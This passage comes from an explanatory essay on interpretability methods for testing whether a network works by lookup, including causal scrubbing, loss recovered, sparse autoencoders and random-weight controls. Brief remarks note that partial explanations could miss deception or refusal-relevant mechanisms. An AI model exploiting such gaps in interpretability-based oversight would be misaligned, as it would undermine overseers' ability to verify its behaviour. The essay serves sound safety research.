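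The reverse test is for *sufficiency*. We keep the named parts working, replace everything else with activations from other inputs, and divide the remaining performance by the original. If the matching and copying parts are sufficient, the model should still output "harbour". Barez and colleagues report that, in practice, a set of parts is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. One reason is redundancy. If a network has two routes to an answer, disabling either one alone may do little harm, so each would look unnecessary.

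### Transplanting the match

An *interchange intervention* tests a hypothesis about what an activation represents. We run the model on two inputs, copy the activations of one part of the model from the second run into the first, and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis implies.

For the lookup model, suppose the other input is "the wolf vanished into the", whose closest stored passage continues with "forest". We transplant the match state from the wolf passage into the ship passage. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now predict "forest", even though that doesn't suit a ship, because the copying part uses only the matched passage. A model that computes where ships usually go might change its answer only partly, or switch to another place a ship could enter.

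We can measure how far the answer moves. Suppose the model gives "forest" a probability of 2% after the ship passage and 72% after the wolf passage, and the transplant raises the 2% to 58%. The transplant has then produced (58 − 2)/(72 − 2) = 80% of the full change. The hypothesis also implies that if two different passages about ships have the same closest stored passage, exchanging their match states should leave both answers unchanged.

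The transplant test is much harder to pass by accident than ablation, because the lookup hypothesis predicts a particular wrong answer. But the transplanted activations have to come from the right stage. Activations near the output already encode the chosen word, so transplanting them would carry over "forest" in any language model, whether or not it uses lookup.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test one part at a time. *Causal scrubbing* tests a whole hypothesis by making every exchange the hypothesis permits and measuring how much performance remains.

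Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that takes three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and the third number is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so A's activations on them should be interchangeable, and we can give D the activation that A produced for the other input. We can also replace the third number with anything. Scrubbing starts at the output and works towards the input. At each step, it picks a random substitute from all the inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent at that point. If performance falls, some of the exchanged activations differed in a way that mattered, and the hypothesis is at least partly wrong.

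If a model works by copying its single closest passage, all inputs with the same closest passage are equivalent once the match is complete, so we can exchange their match states freely. These exchanges will make the model's predictions worse if it also uses the tone or length of the text to choose the next word.

A blended lookup is harder to test this way because its answer depends on the exact similarity scores of thousands of stored passages, and no two inputs are likely to share all of them. The only permitted substitute for each input is then the input itself, so scrubbing changes nothing in the blending stage and the hypothesis passes there whether or not it is true. A meaningful test would need a coarser hypothesis, for example that only the ten closest passages and their order matter.

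Redwood Research acknowledge that scrubbing can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis, since it only checks which inputs count as equivalent. In the red and blue machines, "the closer point is *a*" and "*x*₁ is greater than 1" divide the inputs in exactly the same way, so scrubbing the final comparison can't distinguish them. We have to scrub the earlier step, where the two distances are calculated. If we claim that the lookup machine ignores the second coordinate, scrubbing gives each distance calculation a second coordinate from a different random input. The second coordinate's contributions to the two distances no longer cancel, and the machine starts making mistakes.

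### Removing a stored example

One can also test the lookup hypothesis by removing training data. If the model copies its answer from a particular passage, then retraining it without that passage should change the answer to that of the next closest passage.

A test can measure how much a prediction changes when a nearby example is removed, as the weather stations from the first section show. With all four stations, the blended lookup gave 13.0 °C at kilometre 3. Without the station at kilometre 2, most of the weight moves to the one at kilometre 5, and the answer rises to 17.4 °C. If we fit a straight line to the four readings, the prediction at kilometre 3 is 14.4 °C, and removing the same station only moves it to 14.7 °C. The line summarises all the readings, so losing a nearby one makes little difference when the others follow the same trend.

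Removing one passage from a language model's training data may do nothing even if the model is a pure lookup, because the data often contain near copies of it. We would have to remove the whole neighbourhood of similar passages and compare the result with removing equally many random passages. We would also have to repeat the training from several random starting points, since the answer might change between training runs anyway. Even a large change wouldn't prove that the model works by lookup. If we remove every passage in which a ship enters a harbour, a model that learns general facts about ships may also stop producing the word "harbour". The pattern across many queries is better evidence. Under lookup, the effect should be large for queries close to the removed passages, fade as the similarity falls, and be predictable from a similarity measure that we chose beforehand.

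Retraining a large model many times takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effect from gradients. These estimates help find candidate passages, but they are not evidence of lookup by themselves, because Domingos's formula gives such contributions even for the straight line.

### Replacing the network with an explicit lookup

We can also build the lookup that the hypothesis describes and see how often it disagrees with the network. We choose a layer and store its activations for every training example, along with the right answer. For a new input, we run the network up to that layer, find the closest stored activations, and copy their answer. We then compare that answer with the one the whole network gives.

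Suppose a network sorts requests into "safe" and "harmful", and the explicit lookup agrees with it on 960 of 1,000 new requests. This is less impressive if the network calls 900 of them safe, because a program that always answers "safe" would then agree on 900. The lookup has removed 60 of the 100 disagreements that this program leaves. We should also check how confident the network was about the 40 requests on which the lookup still disagrees. If it was nearly undecided, small errors in our copy of the similarity measure could explain the disagreements. If it was confident, it is probably doing something that the lookup leaves out.

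The choice of layer matters just as much. Near the output, all the requests that the network is about to call harmful may already have similar activations, so almost any network would pass the test, just as the cats and dogs could always be described as a lookup. Agreement at an early layer is more informative because the lookup has to reproduce the result of more of the network's computation. Even perfect agreement would only show that the later layers give the same answers as a lookup, as the threshold machine gives the same answers as the stored points. We would still need the transplants to learn whether those layers work by lookup.

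Other replacements are already common in interpretability. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes Circuit Tracer, a 2025 tool from Ameisen and colleagues that replaces some of a language model's components with approximations built from sparse features, which are easier to label. It then draws a graph of how these features influence one another on a single prompt. Because the replacements are approximate, the graph may cover only part of the mechanism. An explicit lookup would have the same limitation, so we need to know how much either replacement misses.

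### Loss recovered and the induction heads

A common measure of this is *loss recovered*. It compares the network's loss with an explanation in place of a part against two reference points, the loss of the intact network and its loss when the part is ablated:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{intact}}}$$

The result is 100% if the explanation does as well as the real part and 0% if it does only as well as ablation. It can also be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't strictly a share.

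In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood Research worked through a real case, a small language model with two layers of eight *attention heads* each. An attention head scores how well the current token (a word or word fragment) matches each earlier token in the text, then copies in an average of information from those earlier tokens, weighted by those scores. This has the same form as the blended weather forecast, except that the store is the text so far, not the training data.

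An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repetitions. Suppose a text has mentioned "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and it now ends in "Mrs. Durs". In the standard account, a head in the first layer has marked each token with the one before it, so the earlier "ley" carries the mark "preceded by urs". At the new "urs", the induction head in the second layer attends to the token with that mark, "ley", and copies it as the next token. This is the simplest form of lookup, with an exact match and a single neighbour.

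Two heads in the small model seemed to behave like this. The researchers measured the loss only on predictions after tokens where looking for repetitions tends to help. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When they gave the two heads activations from an unrelated text, the loss rose by 0.053 to 0.213. They then scrubbed everything that the standard account treats as irrelevant, and the loss was about 0.1945, which recovers 35% of that increase.

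The standard account has three components, and on their own they did better. Scrubbing only the information that the heads copy recovered 90%, scrubbing only the marks on earlier tokens recovered 79%, and scrubbing only the description of the current token recovered 51%. The errors added up when the researchers tested all three together. They then revised the account several times:

| What the induction heads may use, according to the hypothesis | Loss recovered |
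|---|---|
| The standard account: the tokens themselves and the mark from the previous-token head | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens when searching for a match | 76% |
| The full output of the previous-token head and of three heads that link repeated tokens | 91% |
| The last three tokens, treating the repeated-token heads as if they looked only at the current token | 86% |
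| The same, plus a rule for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after quotation marks | 89% |

The highest-scoring hypothesis is less specific, because it leaves several heads running untouched without explaining what they contribute. The researchers preferred a more specific hypothesis that scored a few points lower. Anyone testing a lookup hypothesis would face the same choice. We could start with "copy what followed the last exact match" and raise the score by allowing approximate matches, then longer contexts, then some unexplained influence from other layers. At the extreme, a hypothesis that allows this part of the network to do whatever it does recovers 100% of the loss. The loss recovered is only informative if we also say what the hypothesis rules out.

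The part of a neuron's activation that an explanation fails to predict can also be worth studying. In his dialogue with colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that many neurons look roughly like French detectors but can't all be doing the same thing. He suggested using the explanation to predict a neuron's activation and subtracting the prediction from the real value. He expected the remainder to hold much of what makes the neuron useful to the model. If a French detector is really part of a similarity score, the remainder might distinguish French recipes from French contracts, which would help the network find the right stored passage.

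### How much must an explanation recover?

That 2023 dialogue contains a well-known disagreement about the standard that explanations should meet. Its figures describe the methods and models of the time, but the argument applies to any claim that a network works by lookup.

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, denied that induction heads exist, if the term means heads that the induction hypothesis explains well. He first suggested that the hypothesis might explain less than 1% of what such heads do. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought this far too low and asked for a concrete test, which would replace the heads with a short program that does strict induction and measure the loss recovered compared with setting the heads' outputs to their average. Shlegeris then guessed 10–20%, and Greenblatt said this fitted their scrubbing results. The 35% in the table is higher, but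 it covers only tokens chosen because induction helps there, and the researchers note that measuring on all tokens lowers the figures.

Nanda's best example of a well-explained component was a *copy-suppression* head in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head makes that word less likely. Nanda reported that Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing had recovered 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text while restricting it to this kind of behaviour. The figure fell to 30–40% with a more specific account of how the head finds the words to suppress. Shlegeris replied that 30–40% is not a complete explanation, and that the required standard might be closer to "many nines of reliability" than to a threshold of 50%.

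His reason was that loss recovered gives weak explanations high scores. Ablation makes a language model so bad that even a crude substitute recovers most of the loss. Suppose a large model has a loss of 2, a much weaker one has a loss of 3, and the large model's loss rises to 10 when we ablate it. An explanation that reproduced only the weak model's abilities would recover (10 − 3)/(10 − 2), or about 88%, of the loss, without explaining anything that makes the large model better than the weak one. Nanda proposed measuring how much of the gap between the two models an explanation covers, which would give this one 0%. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the measure, and that we would still have to decide how high a score is enough.

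Greenblatt put the threshold for large models at around 99%. He roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over predicting from word frequencies would perform no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, though he said he still had to check this. He worried that someone could explain 90% of a model and cover only the abilities that raised no safety concerns.

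Nanda called this a compelling point but didn't accept the threshold. He argued that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being 1% better everywhere, so researchers could study those cases directly. He expected models to consist largely of many dull rules of thumb that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% unrealistic. He also suspected that some of the missing performance comes from the tests themselves. For example, one head may normally cancel part of another's output, so replacing either can upset the rest of the network even if the explanation is right. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the test when the explanation might be wrong. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the network around the explanation, which could reduce such side effects. Nanda did agree that anyone hoping to list everything in a model, and so rule out deception,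 would need something like 99.9%.

In the comments on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, Rohin Shah observed that existing methods reach 99% only by including so much of the model that the explanation is no longer simple. He guessed that networks really are that messy, while the commenter johnswentworth expected the opposite and blamed primitive methods. A successful lookup explanation would be an exception to this trade-off between completeness and simplicity. It could be complete with a procedure that fits in a few lines, even though its store may be enormous.

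Researchers have not settled on a threshold since then. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say that a circuit (a set of connected parts said to produce a behaviour) typically explains 60–80% of the behaviour's variance, but they cite no study for the figure. It can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 99%, which measures loss recovered rather than variance explained. Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on several measures at once. Besides the causal tests and loss recovered, these include whether the findings hold when the random seed changes or the input is reworded, and whether people predict the network's behaviour better with the explanation than without it. Newer methods also look for the circuit behind a single prompt, because the parts that matter can vary greatly between prompts. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda, who now leads interpretability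 work at Google DeepMind, no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many.

Greenblatt is right that a high average can hide what matters, but that is also a reason not to rely on 99%. Suppose we test a lookup explanation of a model's refusals on 1,000 harmful requests. Of these, 990 resemble refusals in the training data, and the explicit lookup predicts the model's response to every one. The other ten resemble no stored refusal, but the model refuses them anyway, so the lookup gets all ten wrong. The explanation scores 99%, yet it fails in every case where lookup and the trait account predict different behaviour. To choose between the two, we should test mainly on requests like those ten and report the score on them separately.

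## Can an explanation pass the tests and still be wrong?

An explanation can do well on a fair sample of inputs, pass intervention tests and still describe the wrong mechanism. One possible cause is that the tool used to produce the explanation favours certain descriptions whatever the network does.

### Giraffes or furriness?

Lucius Bushnaq's network uses fifty numbers, such as furriness and size, to draw animals, yet he guessed that a sparse autoencoder would list "giraffe" and "elephant". To see why, suppose the network has only two numbers, and its drawing layers receive a furriness of 3 and a neck length of 4 whenever someone requests a giraffe.

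A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce activations from its dictionary while using few entries. Many versions do this by penalising the sum of the active entries' strengths. Suppose every entry has length one and the activations are (3, 4). A furriness entry at strength 3 and a neck entry at strength 4 reproduce them exactly, with a penalty of 7. A single "giraffe" entry, which points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), also reproduces them exactly at strength 5, with a penalty of 5. Training will therefore favour the giraffe entry as long as the dictionary has room for an entry for each animal.

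Simple interventions would seem to confirm this entry, and could mislead someone into thinking that the network looks up a stored giraffe and copies it out. If we subtract the entry, the activations become (0, 0) and the giraffe disappears from the drawing. If we add it back, the giraffe returns. Setting the activations by hand to suit a unicorn, as in Bushnaq's example, would expose the mistake, because a network that retrieved stored animals would draw the closest one instead of a unicorn.

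Bushnaq argued that this is a general problem with looking for rarely active entries. Good summary variables combine freely, as temperature and volume do for a gas, and they can all be active at once. "Giraffe" and "elephant" exclude each other, so a list of animals is an inefficient way to describe what the drawing layers use. He also expected a larger dictionary to contain more specific entries such as "fat giraffe".

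Real dictionaries change with their size. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe experiments by Leask and colleagues, who trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same language model. About a third of the entries in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one, and entries in the larger one could be broken down into simpler entries. Results also depend on how many entries can be active at once. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, report an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. One common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 entries at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50.

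A separate post in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* questions the assumption that a layer's activations are the sum of all the features the model represents there. Its counterexample is a language model with a thousand animal features in a space of only fifty dimensions. In the two-number version, we can read "giraffe", furriness and neck length off the activations, but adding all three gives (6, 8) instead of the actual activations, (3, 4).

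As nostalgebraist objected, a language model works on only about one of its many tasks at a time. No text requires it to track an animal's height, the mood of a Latin verb and a half-finished line of code at once. The attributes for any one task are therefore inactive most of the time, and a search for rarely active entries could find them. The dictionary's limited size also favours attributes over whole cases. Suppose a model handles 300 tasks, each with fifty attributes that combine into a thousand common cases. Listing every case would take 300,000 entries, while listing every attribute would take 15,000, so an autoencoder with 30,000 entries would have to use attributes for most tasks.

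This is a good reason not to apply the animal example directly to language models, but it doesn't settle what their dictionaries contain. An autoencoder that allows 32 active entries at a time, a setting researchers use, can't represent fifty attributes separately even if its dictionary has room for them. Whether we find "giraffe" or "furriness" depends partly on the dictionary size and the number of active entries that the researcher chose, so an entry labelled "giraffe" is weak evidence that the model stores giraffes.

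### Networks with random weights

The patterns a tool finds may also come from the data. Photographs of trees resemble one another, so their activations may form a cluster even in a network that has learned nothing about trees. A sparse autoencoder could give that cluster an entry, which we would then label "tree".

The random-weight check mentioned earlier can reveal this. Julius Adebayo and colleagues made it well known in 2018 by applying it to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. Some of the methods produced much the same map whether or not the network had learned anything.

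Early results for sparse autoencoders were more encouraging. In the comments on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, Sam Marks described an experiment he ran with Aaron Mueller and David Bau on Pythia-70m, a small language model with 70 million weights. They trained autoencoders on the model's activations, then randomised its weights and trained new autoencoders. The dictionaries from the random model looked bad. Most entries were active on more than 10% of tokens, with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token such as "man". The researchers also tried keeping the trained *embeddings*, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. The best entries then responded to a few related words such as "make", "makes" and "making".

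Elsewhere in the comments, a participant reported a comparison of whole dictionaries by matching their entries. On a scale where 1 means identical, two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starts scored above 0.95. A dictionary from a trained model and one from a randomised model scored below 0.3, though the participant gave this figure from memory. This suggests that training the model made a large difference. But two autoencoders may agree because they share the same bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the entries are right.

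Another commenter reported that Anthropic ran a version of the same check in 2023, on a one-layer language model, and also found the random model's entries much less interpretable. According to a further comment, however, the random and trained models first received similar automatic scores, and the trained one scored higher only after some allowance for entries that respond to a single token.

A larger study reached a less comfortable conclusion. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

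| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Randomised except for the embeddings | As trained | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Before training | Original starting values | Original starting values |
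| Control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | As trained |

The control removes even the connection between a word and its own earlier appearances, so no method should find anything to interpret in it.

Heap and colleagues picked 100 entries at random from each autoencoder. They gave a larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, examples of text on which an entry was active, and it generated a short explanation. They then gave it texts with some tokens highlighted, and it used the explanation to classify the highlighting as right or wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1.

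On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In many settings, the autoencoders also reproduced the activations of the random versions about as accurately as those of the trained versions. Loss recovered was not a useful comparison, because a random model predicts text so badly that replacing its activations makes no meaningful difference.

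The entries differed between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used *entropy* to measure how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. An entry that responds only to "man" has an entropy of 0 bits, one that responds equally to three words has about 1.6, and one that responds equally to sixteen has 4. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way.

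This explains much of why the scores are high. "Responds to the word *man*" is easy to write and check, and it is true even of a random network, because a random network still produces similar activations each time "man" appears. Heap and colleagues point out that the autoencoder might accurately describe a very simple computation that mostly preserves its input. It would be a mistake to take the high score as evidence of something the network had learned.

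A little algebra shows how random weights can preserve structure. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions out of a large collection, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and most of the numbers in *z* are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few numbers in *z* are active, so an autoencoder can often still find them. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks could even make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which of the two effects matters more in language models.

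Model size accounts for part of the difference between the early and later results. Heap and colleagues also found fairly low scores for random versions of the 70-million-weight model, which Marks had used, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. They suspected that larger autoencoders have more specific entries, which are easier to describe. The method of judging also matters. Marks and his colleagues looked at the entries and noticed that the good ones were about single tokens, which an average score doesn't show.

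The data matter too. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. In language, a rare word usually has a distinct meaning, so a tool that looks for rare events finds meaningful ones at once. But a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not correspond to any rare event in the input.

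*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with random baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that randomising parts of the autoencoder tests whether its training contributed anything, while randomising the language model tests whether the model's training did. An autoencoder could score well and still fail either check.

A claim that the network is doing lookup needs the same control. Suppose we find neighbours using a trained network's middle-layer activations and copy their answers, which match the network's on 960 of 1,000 requests. We then find neighbours using a copy of the network with random weights, and their answers still match the trained network's on 950. The neighbours must come almost entirely from similarities in wording that random weights preserve, so we would learn very little from the 960 matches about what the trained layers do.

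### Several explanations for one network

Even a real, learned mechanism may fit more than one explanation. Suppose a model has two routes to a refusal. One finds similar stored refusals, and the other applies a general rule about harm. The model refuses if either detects a problem, and the two agree on every request in our test set.

If we switch off either the rule or the lookup, the model still gives the right answers, so each route is sufficient. One research team could report that the model works by lookup, another that it follows a rule, and both could cite a successful test. But their explanations make different predictions about a harmful request that resembles no stored refusal. Since neither route is necessary on the test set, both teams should recognize that they may have found only half of the mechanism.

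Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that several circuits in a network can match the same algorithm, and a single circuit can match several algorithms. So neither starting from the algorithm and looking for matching parts nor starting from the parts leads to a unique answer.

A plain lookup table can even be mistaken for a network that reasons in steps. For example, a network could decide whether a three-bit string has an odd number of ones by using one internal unit for each of the eight possible strings. Only the unit for the current string is active, and the output layer gives the answer stored for that unit. Someone might claim that this network first checks whether the first two bits differ, then whether that result differs from the third bit.

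We test the claim with an interchange intervention on the strings 000 and 101. The first two bits are the same in 000 and different in 101. If we copy "different" from the run on 101 into the run on 000, where the third bit is 0, the claim predicts the answer "odd".

To do this, we need a translation between the claimed steps and the network's activations. If we allow any translation, however complicated, we can declare that the units for 010, 011, 100 and 101 mean "different" and the other four mean "same". To change "same" to "different" while keeping the third bit, we switch off the unit for 000 and switch on the unit for 100. The network outputs "odd", as predicted. Every other exchange also succeeds, even though the network never compares any bits, because we compared them ourselves when we wrote the translation.

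The same trick confirms two rival accounts that each start with a different pair of bits, and a third in which the network counts the ones. So at least four wrong accounts of the intermediate steps pass a perfect test.

A stricter test lets us exchange only the part of the activations that lies along fixed directions. The false claim fails this test. If we move the activations for 000 along the direction that separates "same" from "different", the answer stays "even", and no other choice of directions passes all the exchanges. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted translations can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, the team perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a task that those models couldn't do.

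Limiting translations to fixed directions makes the test stricter, but the test would then reject a true explanation if the network encodes a step in a more complicated way. Choosing which translations to allow is like choosing a similarity measure. A translation that is simpler than the computation it supposedly reveals is less able to do that computation itself.

### A transplant that opens an unused route

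Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that fixed directions can still mislead. We can reproduce their example, which Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, with two activations.

Suppose the first activation is 1 if the matched passage continues with "forest" and −1 if it continues with "harbour", but no later layer uses this activation. The second activation is always 0 in normal use, but if it rose to 1, a later layer would output "forest". The model chooses its word in some other way. The two activations are (1, 0) for the wolf passage and (−1, 0) for the ship passage.

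Now transplant the part that lies along the diagonal direction, in which both activations increase equally. The wolf passage has a larger component in this direction, and the difference between the two components is the vector (1, 1). Adding this to the ship passage's activations gives

$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second activation is now 1, and the model outputs "forest". The transplant has succeeded, but through a route the model doesn't normally use, so we would wrongly conclude that this direction carries the match.

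One safeguard is to check whether the patched activations resemble any that occur naturally. Here the second activation is never 1 in normal use, so this check would reveal the problem. Another safeguard is to transplant the two activations separately. Neither changes the answer on its own, because one has no effect on later layers and the other is 0 for both passages.

The diagonal direction might still be a convenient way to make the model write "forest". Lamsiyah and colleagues are right to separate this kind of usefulness from faithfulness, because a control can work reliably even if the explanation of why it works is false.

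### Stating assumptions and comparing explanations

Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions under which a successful test would identify the mechanism. Researchers who use a transplant have to assume that it doesn't activate a dormant route and that the chosen parts include every route that matters. Those who use a sparse autoencoder have to assume that its dictionary matches the features the model uses. Lin and Liu also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed.

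Lin and Liu checked ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed them partly and four did not discuss them. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without stating what else would have to be true. In a second check, two people independently examined thirty papers and also found no dedicated section.

These figures are limited evidence of how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and the two readers of the thirty saw only basic details such as titles and abstracts. Those readers agreed on what counted as a partial disclosure for only 57% of the papers. But the proposal doesn't depend on the problem being common. The diagonal transplant would have been easier to doubt if its assumption about dormant routes had been stated beside the result.

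Stating assumptions doesn't tell us what to do when several explanations remain. Sun and Toneva propose treating two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. If we describe only the final decision, "the closer point is *a*" and "*x*₁ is greater than 1" are then the same explanation. They differ if we also describe how the network reaches that decision, because the threshold machine calculates no distances. Sun and Toneva therefore tie every explanation to a chosen level of detail.

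They also devised a way to compare two networks, A and B, without first explaining either. They make a variant of A by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether A's activations are closer to the variant's or to B's, allowing for any linear transformation between them. They then do the same starting from B. If the networks share a mechanism, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

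Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They built six mechanisms by hand and made 100 variants of each. Four of the mechanisms sort the numbers, and two detect duplicates by counting. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs alone would hardly have distinguished them.

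The method also gave sensible results on real language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering parts that the earlier studies had left out of the circuits, so an error in those circuits could affect the scores.

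For the thought experiment, this suggests comparing a trained network with several networks built to do lookup. A high score would be evidence of a shared mechanism, even if nobody yet knew which activations hold the neighbours. A low score would be harder to interpret, since the trained network might use a kind of lookup that none of the built networks uses.

### Stand-ins that fail on new inputs

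Many explanations replace a network, or part of one, with something simpler. The replacement may match the network closely on familiar inputs but differ from it on new ones. Suppose a network has learned the straight line from the weather example, which gives 8 + 2*x* degrees at kilometre *x*. We replace the network with a nearest-neighbour lookup that stores the line's reading at every whole kilometre from 0 to 9.

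Between kilometres 0 and 9, the network and the lookup differ by at most 1 °C. At kilometre 20 the network gives 48 °C, while the lookup copies 26 °C from the last station. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and use the line to explain a network that is really the lookup. The line would again be within 1 °C of the network over the first nine kilometres and 22 °C off at kilometre 20.

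In a 2023 study, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tasks such as matching nested brackets. They then simplified the networks' internal workings, for example by keeping only the main directions in which activations varied or by grouping similar activations. The simplified versions often matched the originals well on inputs like those in training, but less well on inputs that tested generalisation, such as more deeply nested brackets.

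An explanation can pass the tests and still be wrong because we choose the simplification using familiar data. Suppose one activation typically varies by about 10 on ordinary text and another by about 0.1. Variance grows with the square of these amounts, so dropping the second activation loses only about 0.01% of the total. Now suppose an unusual request raises the second activation to 5, and a later layer then triggers a refusal. The simplified model complies with a request that the original refuses, even though the simplification kept about 99.99% of the variance on ordinary text.

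Sparse autoencoders leave a similar gap. If *h* is a list of activations and *ĥ* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the remainder *e* = *h* − *ĥ* contains whatever the dictionary missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding *e* back when researchers edit a dictionary entry, since otherwise they can't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of losing *e*. But with *e* added back, an unedited stand-in matches the network perfectly on every input, because it still includes the part the dictionary missed.

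A perfect match of this kind doesn't show how much the dictionary explains, so we should also measure *e* on unfamiliar inputs. If *e* makes up 5% of the variation on ordinary text and 40% on the unusual requests we care about, the entries describe much less of what the network represents on those requests, even though the outputs still agree.

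## Do interpretability methods find the mechanism when it is already known?

The tests in the last two sections are hard to judge on an ordinary network because nobody knows the right answer. Some researchers have therefore tried interpretability methods on networks trained to follow a known rule or built to use a known mechanism. One of these networks comes close to the thought experiment. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, trained two small networks on labels he had generated with secret rules. He published the networks and challenged others to work out the rules by examining their internals.

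### One stored image and its negative

The first network sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 and 1. Casper later explained in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he had labelled each image by its distance from a template, which was a single image of a "1". He measured the distance by adding up the pixel differences. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and those in between got 0.

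Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge. They first plotted the activations of the 200 units just before the output for all the images, using the two directions in which the activations varied most. The points formed a V. Images that the network labelled 0 were at the corner, and those it labelled 1 lay along the two arms. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then generated, for each unit, an image that activates it strongly. Many of these images looked like a "1" or its photographic negative. Casper had published the template as a hint, without saying what it was for. The template was the outermost point on one arm, and its negative matched the other arm.

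They concluded that 48 units detect similarity to the template, 31 detect similarity to its negative, and the other 121 do nothing useful. The network answers 1 if either group of detectors responds strongly, and 0 otherwise.

Casper's rule involves no negative, but a little algebra shows why the network has detectors for one. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let *x*ⱼ and *c*ⱼ be the pixels of an image and of the template. If every template pixel is exactly 0 or 1, then

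$$\sum_j |x_j-c_j|=\sum_j c_j-2\sum_j x_j\big(c_j-\tfrac12\big)$$

The left side is Casper's distance. The last sum on the right is the similarity score that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn arrived at by trial and error, so the two rules are almost the same. (Real digits have some grey pixels, which makes the match approximate.) With four pixels and the template (1, 1, 0, 0), it works like this:

| Image | Distance to the template | Distance to the negative | Similarity score |
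|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The two distances always add up to the number of pixels, so an image far from the template is close to the negative.

The solvers' rule gives the same label as the network for 96.2% of images, while always answering 1 would match the network on only about half. The network gets 95.6% of Casper's test labels right, so its mistakes may account for much of the remaining disagreement.

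Interventions supported the explanation, though the first attempt failed. Setting the detectors to zero pushed nearly every image into class 1, because the negative detectors' resting level isn't zero. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then set each unit to the lowest value it takes on any real image. Disabling the negative detectors this way reduced the network's accuracy to chance on images close to the negative and hardly affected images close to the template. Disabling the template detectors did the opposite. In a causal scrubbing test, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same when the swapped images had nearly equal similarity scores.

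Standard methods succeeded in revealing that the network compares its input with a stored image. However, Casper reports that one person used the hint to find the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network, although Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't need the hint. The network also never has to choose between neighbours with different answers, since a match with the template and a match with its negative both give the answer 1. The challenge showed that the methods can find a similarity score, but not that they can find a search through thousands of stored examples.

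### A rule the network never learned

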